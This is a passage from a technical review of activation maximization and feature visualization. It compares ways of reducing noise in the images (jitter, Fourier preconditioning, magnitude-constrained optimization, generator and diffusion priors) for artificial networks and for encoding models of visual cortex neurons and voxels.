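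The detail in the MEIs could still have been noise in the nonlinear model. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) recorded responses to photographs on three separate days in *Inception in visual cortex*, an earlier version of the work with two mice, and made MEIs from a model of each day's data. Images for the same cell looked alike across days, which would be unlikely if the detail were an accident of one recording or one training run.

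### Jitter, rotation and scaling

A different approach is to alter the image slightly at random before each gradient step. The search then maximizes the average response

E[ f(τ(x)) ],

where τ is a random transformation, such as a shift of a few pixels (called jitter), a small rotation or a slight change of size, and E is the average over all such transformations. The image has to excite the target in every version, not just in one exact alignment with the pixel grid.

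The 2 by 2 example shows why this removes grid patterns. Shifting the image by one pixel sideways, down or both puts a different pixel of each block under the weight of −1. Every pixel's gradient, averaged over the four possible alignments, is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the grid disappears. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even small transformations work very well, especially when combined with a method that directly targets high frequencies.

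These methods do not always remove all the noise. The 2019 paper *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* applied activation maximization to networks that had learned by trial and error to choose actions. Of the simple remedies tested, a blur combined with random shifts and scaling worked best, but some of the patterns caused by strided convolutions remained after the 20-step search.

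Transformations also average away detail whose effect depends on exact position, size or orientation. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, so fine texture near the edge of the picture remains only if it still raises the objective after large displacements. Shifts do little harm to a channel objective, because it adds up the channel's responses at all positions. They are riskier for a neuron that responds to only one fixed place in the image. A simple cell in V1 responds to light in some parts of its receptive field and darkness in others, and a shift of half a cycle swaps the light and dark stripes of its preferred pattern. If the jitter covers that range, averaging favours a pattern with no stripes.

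### Preconditioning and decorrelated colours

Reducing high frequencies in the gradient slows their growth without stopping it, whereas repeatedly blurring the image holds them at a fixed level. Suppose again that the gradient pushes on a wave with constant strength g, but is multiplied by a factor G before each step. After T steps of size ε, the wave has magnitude TεGg, which keeps growing with T even if G is small. High frequencies can therefore still appear if the gradient keeps increasing them.

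Scaling the gradient in this way is called preconditioning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did it by changing the numbers that the search adjusts. They described an image by its Fourier coefficients z instead of its pixels, with

x = F⁻¹(w·z),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels, and w is a fixed scale for each frequency. They chose w so that waves of every frequency have equal energy in the new coordinates when the image is a typical photograph. Because the magnitude of the waves in photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, w has to fall in the same way.

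Plain gradient ascent applies the scale w twice. The gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to the wave, and the resulting change in z is multiplied by w again when z is converted back to the image. A wave at ten times the frequency therefore changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each number according to the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels one of the two factors, so the slowdown is closer to tenfold.

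#### Colour

The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set and chose uncorrelated colour coordinates u. Cholesky decomposition factors the colour covariance matrix Σ into LLᵀ. The search adjusts u, and the colour is Lu. A colour gradient g becomes Lᵀg in the new coordinates, and converting back to colour multiplies it by L, so the image changes in the direction Σg. The frequency scaling also applies twice in this way.

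Suppose there are only two colour channels, red and green, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which makes the picture redder and less green, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness then changes 19 times as fast as the balance between red and green. This suppresses garish coloured speckle, but it makes the search take longer for a unit that detects a saturated colour.

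#### How strong the mouse filter is

Walker and colleagues kept the pixels as they were and filtered the gradient at each step. The filter in the 2018 preprint is

G(f_x, f_y) = (f_x² + f_y²)^(−α), with α = 0.1,

where f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical spatial frequencies. At ten times the frequency, f_x² + f_y² is 100 times as large, so the filter multiplies the gradient by 100^(−0.1) ≈ 0.63 relative to the lower frequency. That is a weak filter. In an image 64 pixels wide, the finest vertical stripes have 32 times the frequency of the broadest, and they still keep 32^(−0.2) = 0.5 of the gradient. The scaling in *Feature Visualization* would leave 1/1,024 under plain gradient ascent. In the mouse procedure, the blur probably does more than the filter to keep noise out.

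Walker and colleagues chose α = 0.1 by looking at the resulting images, so their expectations about what an MEI should look like may have influenced how much fine detail it contains. The same holds for network images, since researchers usually tune those settings by eye too.

### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

The procedure in *Feature Visualization* fails on many newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The problem did not occur in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. Fel and colleagues suggest that frequency scaling may no longer suppress the noise once a network is deep enough, and that adding transformations doesn't fix this. But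 VGG and vision transformers differ in more than depth, so the cause is uncertain.

Their alternative, magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), writes each Fourier coefficient as r·e^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. They compute the average magnitude of each wave over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and keep r fixed at that value. The search changes only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ], over all phases φ.

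MACO fixes the magnitude at each frequency, so high-frequency energy cannot build up. The search adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of values to adjust, and there is no penalty weight to tune. The fixed magnitudes also determine the image's norm, so MACO satisfies a contrast cap automatically, as long as no pixel value has to be clipped to fit the displayable range.

MACO still transforms the image in two ways at each step, adding random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel and enlarging a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0. They also averaged the gradients from the whole search to find the regions that mattered most, and made the rest of the image transparent.

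Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by citing experiments in which people recognized objects mainly from phase. Those experiments concern human vision, so they are better evidence that a person will find the image readable than that it shows what the network responds to. For a linear unit, the best phases are those of the unit's filter, but the magnitudes come from the photographs, whatever the filter's own magnitudes are. If the unit detects only fine stripes of one width, unconstrained optimization puts all the contrast into those stripes. MACO must also include the broad light and dark areas of an average photograph, which leaves the stripes only their usual small share of the contrast. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal something about a network, including a feature that the network should not be relying on.

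They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using FlexiViT, another vision transformer, and measured the class score (logit) that the images reached. The full method reached 5.12. The score was 5.05 after they removed the transparency mask, 8.18 after they also removed the crops, and 11.7 after they also removed the added noise. The frequency-scaling method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reached 3.22 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. In both methods, the transformations reduced the activation by more than half, but they brought the images closer to real photographs of the class by two statistical measures. Fixing the magnitudes appears to lower the activation much less, since the two methods reach similar scores without transformations.

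The most natural-looking image is therefore not the most exciting one, and a researcher has to decide how much activation to give up for naturalness. Generators and diffusion models, which learn from photographs what images look like, produce even more natural-looking images.

### Two recipes side by side

The hand-designed methods for removing noise work in combination. The table compares the procedure that produced most of the images in *Feature Visualization* with the one that produced the mouse MEIs.

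| | Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) | Walker and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly channels of GoogLeNet | Single neurons in mouse V1, through an encoding model |
| Starting image | Random noise | Gaussian white noise |
| Gradient | From the network itself | Average over four copies of the model |
| Search | 2,560 steps of Adam, learning rate 0.05 | Repeated addition of the gradient until convergence |
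| Frequency scaling | Fourier coordinates with equal energy at all frequencies | Low-pass filter on the gradient, α = 0.1 |
| Colour | Decorrelated | Greyscale images |
| Blur | None listed | Gaussian blur after every step, narrowing over time |
| Transformations, in order | Pad by 16 pixels; jitter by up to 16 pixels; scale by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05; rotate by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5; jitter by up to 8 pixels; crop the padding | None listed |
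| After the search | No contrast matching listed | Mean luminance and RMS contrast set to common values |

The biggest difference is that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rely on transformations and the mouse recipe relies on blurring. The size and position of the pattern may explain this. A 16-pixel jitter is a quarter of the width of the mouse model's 64-pixel image and could move the pattern out of a neuron's receptive field.

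The noise may also have a different source. Walker and colleagues describe the core of their model as three convolutional layers and mention no strides or pooling in it, so the grid patterns seen in large classifiers are unlikely to be the main problem. Much of the noise in the mouse images probably comes from errors in the fitted model.

### Does preconditioning change the answer?

In principle, preconditioning changes only the path the search takes. The objective and its peaks stay the same, because a point where the gradient is zero still has a zero gradient after scaling. If there is a single peak and the search runs long enough, it should end in the same place with or without scaling.

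Real searches often stop well before that. Suppose the response has one peak, and each step brings a low-frequency wave 1% closer to its value at the peak. If preconditioning makes a fine wave a hundred times slower, each step brings it only 0.01% closer. After 2,560 steps, the low-frequency wave has almost arrived, while the fine wave has covered about 23% of its distance. After 25,600 steps, the fine wave would have covered 92%. At the usual number of steps, preconditioning therefore gives a smoother image than the true peak, although it would not in an unlimited search.

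When the activation has several peaks, searches with and without gradient scaling may end at different ones, however long they run, because scaling changes the search direction from the first step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which also runs its search on Fourier coefficients, mentions this as a possible effect of doing so.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert left open whether preconditioning only speeds up gradient descent or also changes the image it produces. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow and had not converged. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off all other methods of reducing noise.

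Preconditioning does change the result, however, for a linear-nonlinear model without a contrast cap. The gradient always points along the model's filter, and if the response can rise without limit, the search has no maximum to reach and keeps moving in the same direction. Without preconditioning, that direction is the filter itself, which is also the best image at any fixed contrast. Preconditioning changes the direction to a filtered version of the filter, and matching the contrast afterwards does not correct the shape.

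The size of the error depends on the strength of the scaling. Take a filter made of two waves of equal magnitude, one at ten times the frequency of the other. With the mouse filter the magnitudes end up in the ratio 1 to 0.63. At equal contrast, the weighted sum for this image is

(1 + 0.63) / (√(1 + 0.63²) · √2) ≈ 0.975

of the highest possible value, a loss of about 2.5%. With the hundredfold slowdown of plain gradient ascent in the coordinates of *Feature Visualization*, the ratio would be 1 to 0.01 and the loss about 29%. So preconditioning can select the answer, and not merely speed up the search. In the mouse recipe its own contribution is probably small. The blur adds to it, which is why Walker and colleagues call their images for the linear-nonlinear model highly regularized receptive fields.

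### Averaging over copies of the model

Averaging the gradient over four trained copies is a remedy for a kind of error that only a fitted model can have. Write the prediction of copy k as

g_k(x) = f(x) + s(x) + e_k(x),

where f is the neuron's true average response, s is an error that all the copies share and e_k is an error peculiar to copy k. The average over four copies is f + s plus the average of the four individual errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, averaging halves their typical size, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of copies.

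The shared error s remains in full. All four copies have the same design and were trained on the same photographs, so they may all make the same wrong prediction about the neuron. Adding more copies would not reveal this error, which would show up only if the image were shown to the animal.

A researcher who examines a network directly has f itself, so both error terms are zero. If a patch of speckle excites a unit, the unit really does respond to speckle, even if that is uninformative. Averaging over several retrained copies of the network would also be difficult to interpret, because unit 97 of a layer in one trained classifier need not correspond to unit 97 in another, whereas each output of an encoding model stands for the same neuron in every copy. Even if researchers could match the classifiers' units, the average would describe what networks of this kind tend to detect rather than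 what the chosen unit detects.

Researchers who fit an encoding model can also reduce noise during training. Walker and colleagues penalized rough patterns in the first layer's weights, most heavily towards the edge of each filter. Smoother filters give a smoother gradient, which prevents some of the noise. Applying this method to a finished network would change the network that researchers want to explain. Similarly, training a classifier to resist adversarial examples makes its images cleaner, but it also produces a different classifier from the original.

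### Recipes in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still build on these methods. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* adjusts the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier coefficients, much as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did, which leaves the magnitudes unconstrained. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) follows MACO's reasoning that penalties and blurring suppress genuine edges and that the older methods do not work on large networks such as ResNets.

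Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied V4 neurons in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. Their project page describes using gradient-based feature visualization both to maximize and to minimize a neuron's predicted activity. A Sinz Lab software package for making MEIs has separate settings for the starting image, the optimizer and the stopping rule. Its introductory example starts from random noise and takes 1,000 steps of ordinary gradient ascent at a rate of 0.1, but users can change any of these settings, so two laboratories can use the same package and still use different methods.

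## Learned models of natural images as constraints

Blurring and frequency scaling build one fact about photographs into the search, that fine detail is usually weaker than broad shapes. A network trained on many photographs captures much more, for instance that dogs have four legs and that lawn mowers tend to stand on grass. Researchers use such networks either by searching over the codes of a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, or by steering a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many small steps.

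The resulting images are usually easier to recognize than those from hand-designed methods, but it is harder to tell whether their content comes from the target or the generator. If the image for a lawn mower unit shows grass, the unit may respond to grass, or the generator may rarely produce a mower without grass.

### Searching over a generator's codes

Write G for the generator and z for its code. The search now looks for

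z* = argmax [ f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ],

and the synthesized image is G(z*). Backpropagation carries the gradient from the target to the pixels, as before, and then on through the generator to the code. If g is the gradient for the pixels and J lists how much each pixel changes with each number in the code, the gradient of the response for the code is Jᵀg. A small step along it changes the image by roughly εJJᵀg. Decorrelating the colours gave a step of the same form, LLᵀg, but that only made some colours slower to reach. A generator has far fewer code numbers than pixels, so it puts most images out of reach altogether.

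Suppose a generator has a single code number, z, and produces two-pixel images of the form (z, z), with contrast capped at 10. For a unit with weights (3, 4), the best available image is (7.07, 7.07), which gives a response of 49.5 out of a possible 50. A unit with weights (4, −3), which responds to a bright pixel beside a dark one, has the same best available image, so nobody could tell the two units apart from these images. The second unit's response is only 7.07, although (8, −6) would give 50.

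Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that runs CaffeNet backwards. CaffeNet's sixth layer, fc6, turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers, and the generator learns to rebuild the photograph from them. Its training has three goals:

- the pixels of the rebuilt image should be close to the original;
- the features that CaffeNet computes from the two images should also be close;
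- a second network, which learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, should fail to do so.

During the search, only the code changes, while the generator and the target network stay fixed. The images are 227 by 227 pixels in colour, so the 4,096 numbers in the code control 154,587 pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and limited each number in the code to a range, from zero to three standard deviations, based on its values for real photographs. This limit improved the images substantially, probably because it keeps the search close to the codes used to train the generator. They chose the other settings by trying random combinations and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. An image's recognizability did not correlate with the activation it produced.

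The results also depended on which layer the generator inverted. Generators for CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those for its fully connected layers produced whole objects. Each number in the code from fc6, a fully connected layer, depends on the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small area, so the search has to set each area separately and nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four.

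The generator also worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 types of places, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet. Image quality was worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. This may be partly because gradients have to pass through more layers in deeper networks. Even for CaffeNet's hidden units, the method produced poor images of human and animal faces. A muddled image may therefore reflect the generator's limits rather than an unclear preference in the unit.

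### The same generator in the visual cortex

Ponce and colleagues used this generator in XDream. A recording yields few responses, so searching over the generator's few thousand inputs instead of every pixel helps a great deal.

Most image generators of this period were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn only to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the fc6 generator is more flexible because it was also trained on the codes of real photographs, and codes unlike any of these can produce arbitrary combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that need not form an object. This looser prior helps when a neuron's preferences are unknown, though the images look less like photographs.

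### Steering a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix photographs with random noise n,

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n,

where x₀ is the clean photograph and a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. A network learns to estimate n from the mixture. To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes some of it and repeats. The estimate n̂ also gives the direction in which noisy images become more probable, because the gradient of log p(x_t) is approximately −n̂/√(1 − a).

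Guidance adds the target's gradient at each step:

n′ = n̂ − λ · ∂f/∂x_t.

There is an obstacle. The early images are almost pure noise, and an encoding model fitted to responses to clean photographs cannot say how a neuron would respond to them. Fitting one that can would mean showing noisy pictures to the animals. Instead, the computer estimates the finished image at every step,

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · n̂) / √a,

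calculates the response to that, and passes the gradient back to x_t.

Suppose a is 0.25 and a pixel of x_t has the value −0.566. With a noise estimate of −1, the finished pixel would be (−0.566 + 0.866)/0.5 = 0.6. If brightening that pixel raises the target's response, guidance lowers the noise estimate, say to −1.1, and the finished pixel becomes 0.77. The next denoising step starts from an image that includes this change, so the diffusion model fits the rest of the picture to it.

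This procedure can in principle reach any image, because a large enough λ can outweigh the diffusion model. Adding the two gradients amounts to gradient ascent on log p(x) + βf(x), where β sets the weight of the response. This is the regularized objective from the beginning of the report, with −log p(x) as the penalty. Because each step also adds noise, an ideal version of the procedure would sample images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(βf(x)) rather than converge to the maximum.

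#### Regions of the human cortex

Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, applied guidance to whole regions of human cortex with a method called BrainDiVE. They used functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Four people had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. For each person, Luo and colleagues fitted a linear map from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to the voxels' responses. They then steered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, towards images with a high average predicted response across the voxels in one region. They left the text prompt empty, so only the encoding model guided the content.

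They tested this on regions with known preferences for faces, places, bodies, words or food, and used another CLIP-type network to sort the images into those five categories. They ranked photographs by each region's measured response and generated images by its predicted response. In the first participant, an average of 53% of the top 100 photographs matched the region's preferred category across the five regions, compared with 77% of the top 100 of 1,000 generated images. In the second participant, the figures were 63.6% and 78.8%.

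These results show that the encoding model has learned the regions' broad preferences, but they are weaker evidence that the images would excite the regions more than photographs do. The encoder that ranked the images and the network that sorted them were trained on the same collection of captioned pictures, so they may share errors. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the images still need to be tested on people in a scanner. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE with a different encoder and again found the expected categories, but that encoder also picked the best five of the 200 images generated with it.

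In one BrainDiVE result, the prior's effect on the images is also hard to separate from the brain region's. Luo and colleagues split the food-selective voxels into two groups and asked people to compare the groups' images. For the first participant's photographs, evaluators judged the second group's images more colourful in 42% of comparisons and the first group's in 19%. With generated images, the gap grew to 79% against 6%. The second group's images also contained more fruit and vegetables, by 80% to 11%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method brings out real differences between the groups. But colourful food in photographs is often fruit or vegetables, so voxels that responded only to saturated colour could produce the same pictures.

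#### Single neurons in macaque V4

Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), made MEIs for V4 neurons with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The diffusion model produces 256-by-256-pixel colour images, which they shrank to 100 by 100 and converted to greyscale before passing them to the encoding model. They scaled the response gradient to length 1 at each step, fixed the norm of the image, and kept the best of three images from different random starts.

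They had two encoding models for the same 1,244 neurons. One used features from a ResNet already trained to classify photographs. The other learned its features from the recordings and used attention, which lets each neuron's readout draw on different locations in different images. Having two designs allowed a stricter test than averaging copies of one. They synthesized images for 90 neurons using one group of five models, then measured the predicted responses in a separate group with either the same design or the other one.

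| Images made on | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet models | Other ResNet models | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet models | Attention models | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention models | Other attention models | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention models | ResNet models | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The numbers are average predicted responses. Diffusion did better in every row, and every difference except the first was statistically significant. When the images were transferred to a different design, diffusion's advantage was 19% in one direction and 24% in the other.

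Diffusion images still lost much of their effect when tested on models of a different design. On the ResNet models, diffusion images made using ResNet models reached 11.76, while those made using attention models reached 5.50. A good part of what makes an image exciting for one model is therefore specific to that model's design, and the diffusion prior removes only some of it.

The cross-design test also cannot reveal errors that both designs share. Both models learned from responses of the same neurons, and a prior built from photographs keeps the search near the kind of images on which the models are most likely to agree. This restriction is sensible because the models are probably most accurate on those images too. But if the image that most excites a neuron is far from any photograph, the search could settle on a less exciting image for which both models predict a strong response. Pierzchlewicz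 and colleagues expect their images to drive real neurons at least as well as images from gradient ascent do, a prediction that needs to be tested with recordings.

Diffusion was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image compared with 219. Speed matters in an inception loop because a neuron may drift out of the recording, or its preferences may change, before its image is ready.

The weight λ, which they call the energy scale, controls how natural the images look. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the predicted response but made the images look less natural. At the settings used for MEIs, the attention model's diffusion images looked more complex and natural than its gradient-ascent images, and more like the ResNet model's images. The two models' images may be similar because both models are converging on what the neurons prefer, or because they share a prior. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues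 warn, citing earlier work, that adding a prior can hide a model's biases.

*Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) moves further up the visual system, to the inferotemporal cortex. It targets groups of hidden variables that a model extracts from the joint activity of 58 recording channels in one monkey and 110 in another. The search starts from an existing picture, such as a face or a car, and changes it under different strengths of guidance. Starting from a picture makes it easier to see what the guidance adds, though the diffusion model still determines what the change can look like.

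### Sampling instead of maximizing

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) also applied guided diffusion to artificial networks, optimizing various objectives taken from image classifiers, including the disagreement between two classifiers. Disagreement helps separate the effects of the target network from those of the prior, because both classifiers receive the same image, made under the same prior, so any difference in their responses must come from the classifiers themselves.

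In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not look for a single best image. They group *Feature Visualization*, MACO and VITAL (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) as methods that optimize one image under a regularizer. Such methods find a peak, which can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, if every pixel is independent noise around mid-grey, the single most probable image is a flat grey square, but practically no sample looks like that.

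They ask instead for a distribution q over images that reaches an average response of at least m while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

minimize E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ], subject to E_q[ f(x) ] ≥ m.

Introducing a multiplier β for the constraint gives the condition log(q(x)/p(x)) = βf(x) + constant, so

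q(x) = p(x)·exp(βf(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the distribution that ideal guided diffusion draws from. (The V4 procedure probably follows it only loosely, since it rescales the gradient at every step.)

Suppose 90% of natural images evoke a response of 0, 9% evoke 2 and 1% evoke 4. Activation maximization would show only the last kind. With β = 1, the three shares become 43%, 32% and 26%, and with β = 2 they become 2.5%, 13.8% and 83.7%. A moderate β therefore gives a wider range of images that excite the target, but also many that do not excite it at all.

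Zhou and colleagues draw their samples with EnergyDPS. At each step, this method estimates the finished image, takes an ordinary denoising step, and adds the response gradient, scaled in proportion to β. They targeted features in DINOv3, a recent vision model. To find the features, they trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity with a few active features from a large set. A feature can draw on many units, so it is closer to the directions discussed earlier than to a single unit.

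The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator, on 100 randomly chosen features with high activation. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.20 for EnergyDPS, 16.51 for MACO and 15.34 for DiffExplainer. Without knowing which method had made the images, four people and two language models described what each set of four images had in common and rated how clear the shared content was from 1 to 4. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. The language models ranked the methods in much the same order, and the descriptions of EnergyDPS images were the most similar to one another.

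This is good evidence that the images are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are right, because nobody used the descriptions to predict the features' responses to new images. People could agree that an image shows a bird because the diffusion model draws birds well, even if the feature responds to only part of the bird. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that affect the network's responses.

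### Separating the target's preference from the prior's

A learned prior can mislead in two ways. It can exclude the pattern that the target responds to most strongly, as in the two-pixel example, or it can add things that don't affect the target's response. The second problem arises because the guided gradient combines the gradients of f and log p. Wherever changing the picture doesn't change f, the gradient of f is zero, so log p alone determines what appears. If a unit responds only to the blades and handle of a lawn mower, the prior will still add a lawn, because photographs of mowers usually include one.

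Nguyen and colleagues regard a synthesized image as better evidence than a photograph of what a unit responds to. They argue that a photograph that excites the lawn mower unit may just happen to contain grass, but if an image synthesized for the unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to it. This reasoning works when the search is over unconstrained pixels. A generator that has learned from photographs, however, may add grass only because grass and lawn mowers often appear together in them.

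Zhou and colleagues guided image generation with both one feature's activation and CLIP's measure of how well the image fits a fixed text prompt. In four examples, the activation stayed between about 16.1 and 17.7 while the fit to the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the subject of the picture changed substantially. They intended this as a warning against adding other goals to the objective. It also means that very different natural-looking images can excite the feature about equally, and that in ordinary guided diffusion the prior strongly influences which of them appears.

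#### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues addressed the objection with a control. They trained three new networks of CaffeNet's design, each to recognize 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained the same kinds of photographs, altered in a different way for each network. The photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. Nguyen and colleagues then used the original generator, without retraining it, to make images for both sets of output units.

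Images generated for units that detect ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours. Images for units that detect altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on how the units were trained. The same generator produced all of these images, so it cannot be the only source of their layout, colour and sharpness. It can also produce images quite unlike the photographs it learned from.

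However, the altered units had to distinguish altered images from normal ones, so a strong preference for altered images was expected. The control shows that a strong preference in the target unit can override the prior, but not what happens when the unit has no preference. If a unit were trained on whole and cut-up dogs under a single label, its response might depend little on layout, yet the generator could still produce a whole dog. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the unit requires a whole dog to respond.

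A second experiment partly fills this gap. Images for some classes, such as the Irish terrier, often showed patches of texture instead of a whole animal. For five such classes, Nguyen and colleagues moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into new classes, then trained a network on the enlarged set of classes. Images for the new classes showed whole objects, such as a standing terrier, but images for the classes with the remaining photographs still did not. So the generator doesn't automatically complete an object when the training photographs vary widely. Only 4% of the photographs in the original terrier class showed the standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, whose images usually did show a whole lamp.

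Both experiments covered only broad properties of the image, judged by eye, for output units whose training classes are known. Hidden units have no labels to check the image against. The networks also shared CaffeNet's design, for which the generator works best, and a unit's preferences might not so easily override a stricter prior, such as a modern diffusion model. Neither experiment tested finer details, such as the grass under the mower. One could test these by training a network on mowers against random backgrounds and checking whether the grass disappears from the image.

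#### Is there an equivalent for neurons?

Researchers can keep the neuron and change the prior, although they cannot retrain a monkey's visual cortex on cut-up photographs and compare the results. The study closest to such a control is *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, in which Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once using responses from the same recording site, with the images from both mixed together. One search used the fc6 generator, and the other used BigGAN, a network trained to generate images of ImageNet objects from codes of 256 numbers.

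BigGAN is a much stricter prior than the fc6 generator. When Wang and Ponce asked each generator to reproduce random photographs, the fc6 generator was much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to draw objects whatever the photograph showed. In the neuron experiments, this difference mattered most early in the visual pathway. In V1, the fc6 search raised the firing rate significantly in 10 of 10 sessions and the BigGAN search in none. In V4, the fc6 search did so in 37 of 38 sessions and the BigGAN search in 20. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the counts were nearly equal, at 67 and 65 of 106. A researcher using only BigGAN could have mistaken a limit of the generator for a lack of strong preferences in V1.

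When both searches succeed, the features that the two images share are better candidates for what the neuron prefers than the features that differ, which depend on the prior. For one inferotemporal site, the search with the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface and the search with BigGAN produced a birdlike animal on grass, and both images evoked similar firing. Both seem to contain a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in the BigGAN image, though that image alone would suggest a neuron that responds to birds.

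Across all sessions, final images made for the same site were only slightly more alike than images made for different sites. Wang and Ponce measured similarity with the features of a ResNet. Same-site pairs scored 0.414 on average and different-site pairs 0.397, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in each group. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to help much in predicting how alike two images will look overall. The image regions most closely linked to firing also matched better for the same site, with a median correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.004. Some of this better match could come from the site's receptive field lying in the same place both times.

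In their control for networks, Nguyen and colleagues changed the target in a known way, so they knew what the image should show. Wang and Ponce instead changed the prior, and the neuron's true preference is unknown. Both of their generators also learned from ImageNet, so a shared bias could be mistaken for the neuron's preference. A closer equivalent to the network control would be to simulate neurons with known preferences, including unnatural ones, fit an encoding model to their responses, and check whether guided diffusion recovers those preferences. This would test the procedure, but not the result for any particular living neuron.

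Another check is to optimize images without a generator. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* did this for human voxels, with no naturalness constraint, because a constraint might have made the images unfaithful to the model, even though the results might be harder to recognize without one. For V4, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares images optimized from several random starts with the photographs, out of 1.2 million from ImageNet, that the encoding model ranks highest for the same neuron. Both kinds of image show curved contours, textured surfaces and particular colour combinations, and in the photographs these features cannot have come from a generator. But the features that a generator learns to combine also occur together in photographs, so if a neuron's highest-ranked photographs all show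 eyes in faces, we cannot tell from them whether the neuron needs the face.

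## Producing several different images for one target

A set of images that all excite the same target but otherwise look different can show which features the target needs. For example, if a neuron still responds strongly to an image that contains an eye without a face, it doesn't need the face. A single image can't show which of its own features are necessary, even if it looks clean or natural.

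### How a single image misleads

Some targets respond about equally to a whole family of images. Hubel's complex cells are the classic example, and neuroscientists often describe them with the energy model,

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are striped filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle. Suppose each filter has a norm of 1 and the two are perpendicular. A striped image with contrast c and phase φ is x = c(cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂), and its response is c²cos²φ + c²sin²φ = c², whatever the phase. Activation maximization returns one phase, which depends on the starting noise. The result looks just like the best image for a simple cell, which responds only when the stripes are in the right place.

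Other targets respond to things that have little in common. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made varied images for one GoogLeNet unit, the images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Someone who had seen only a cat would have called the unit a detector of animal faces. The three researchers take such cases as a sign that single units may not be the right pieces to divide a network into.

The unit whose first picture suggested dogs' heads rather than fur is a milder case. Some of its varied images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so neither the eyes nor the downward curves in the first picture were necessary.

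### Starting from different photographs

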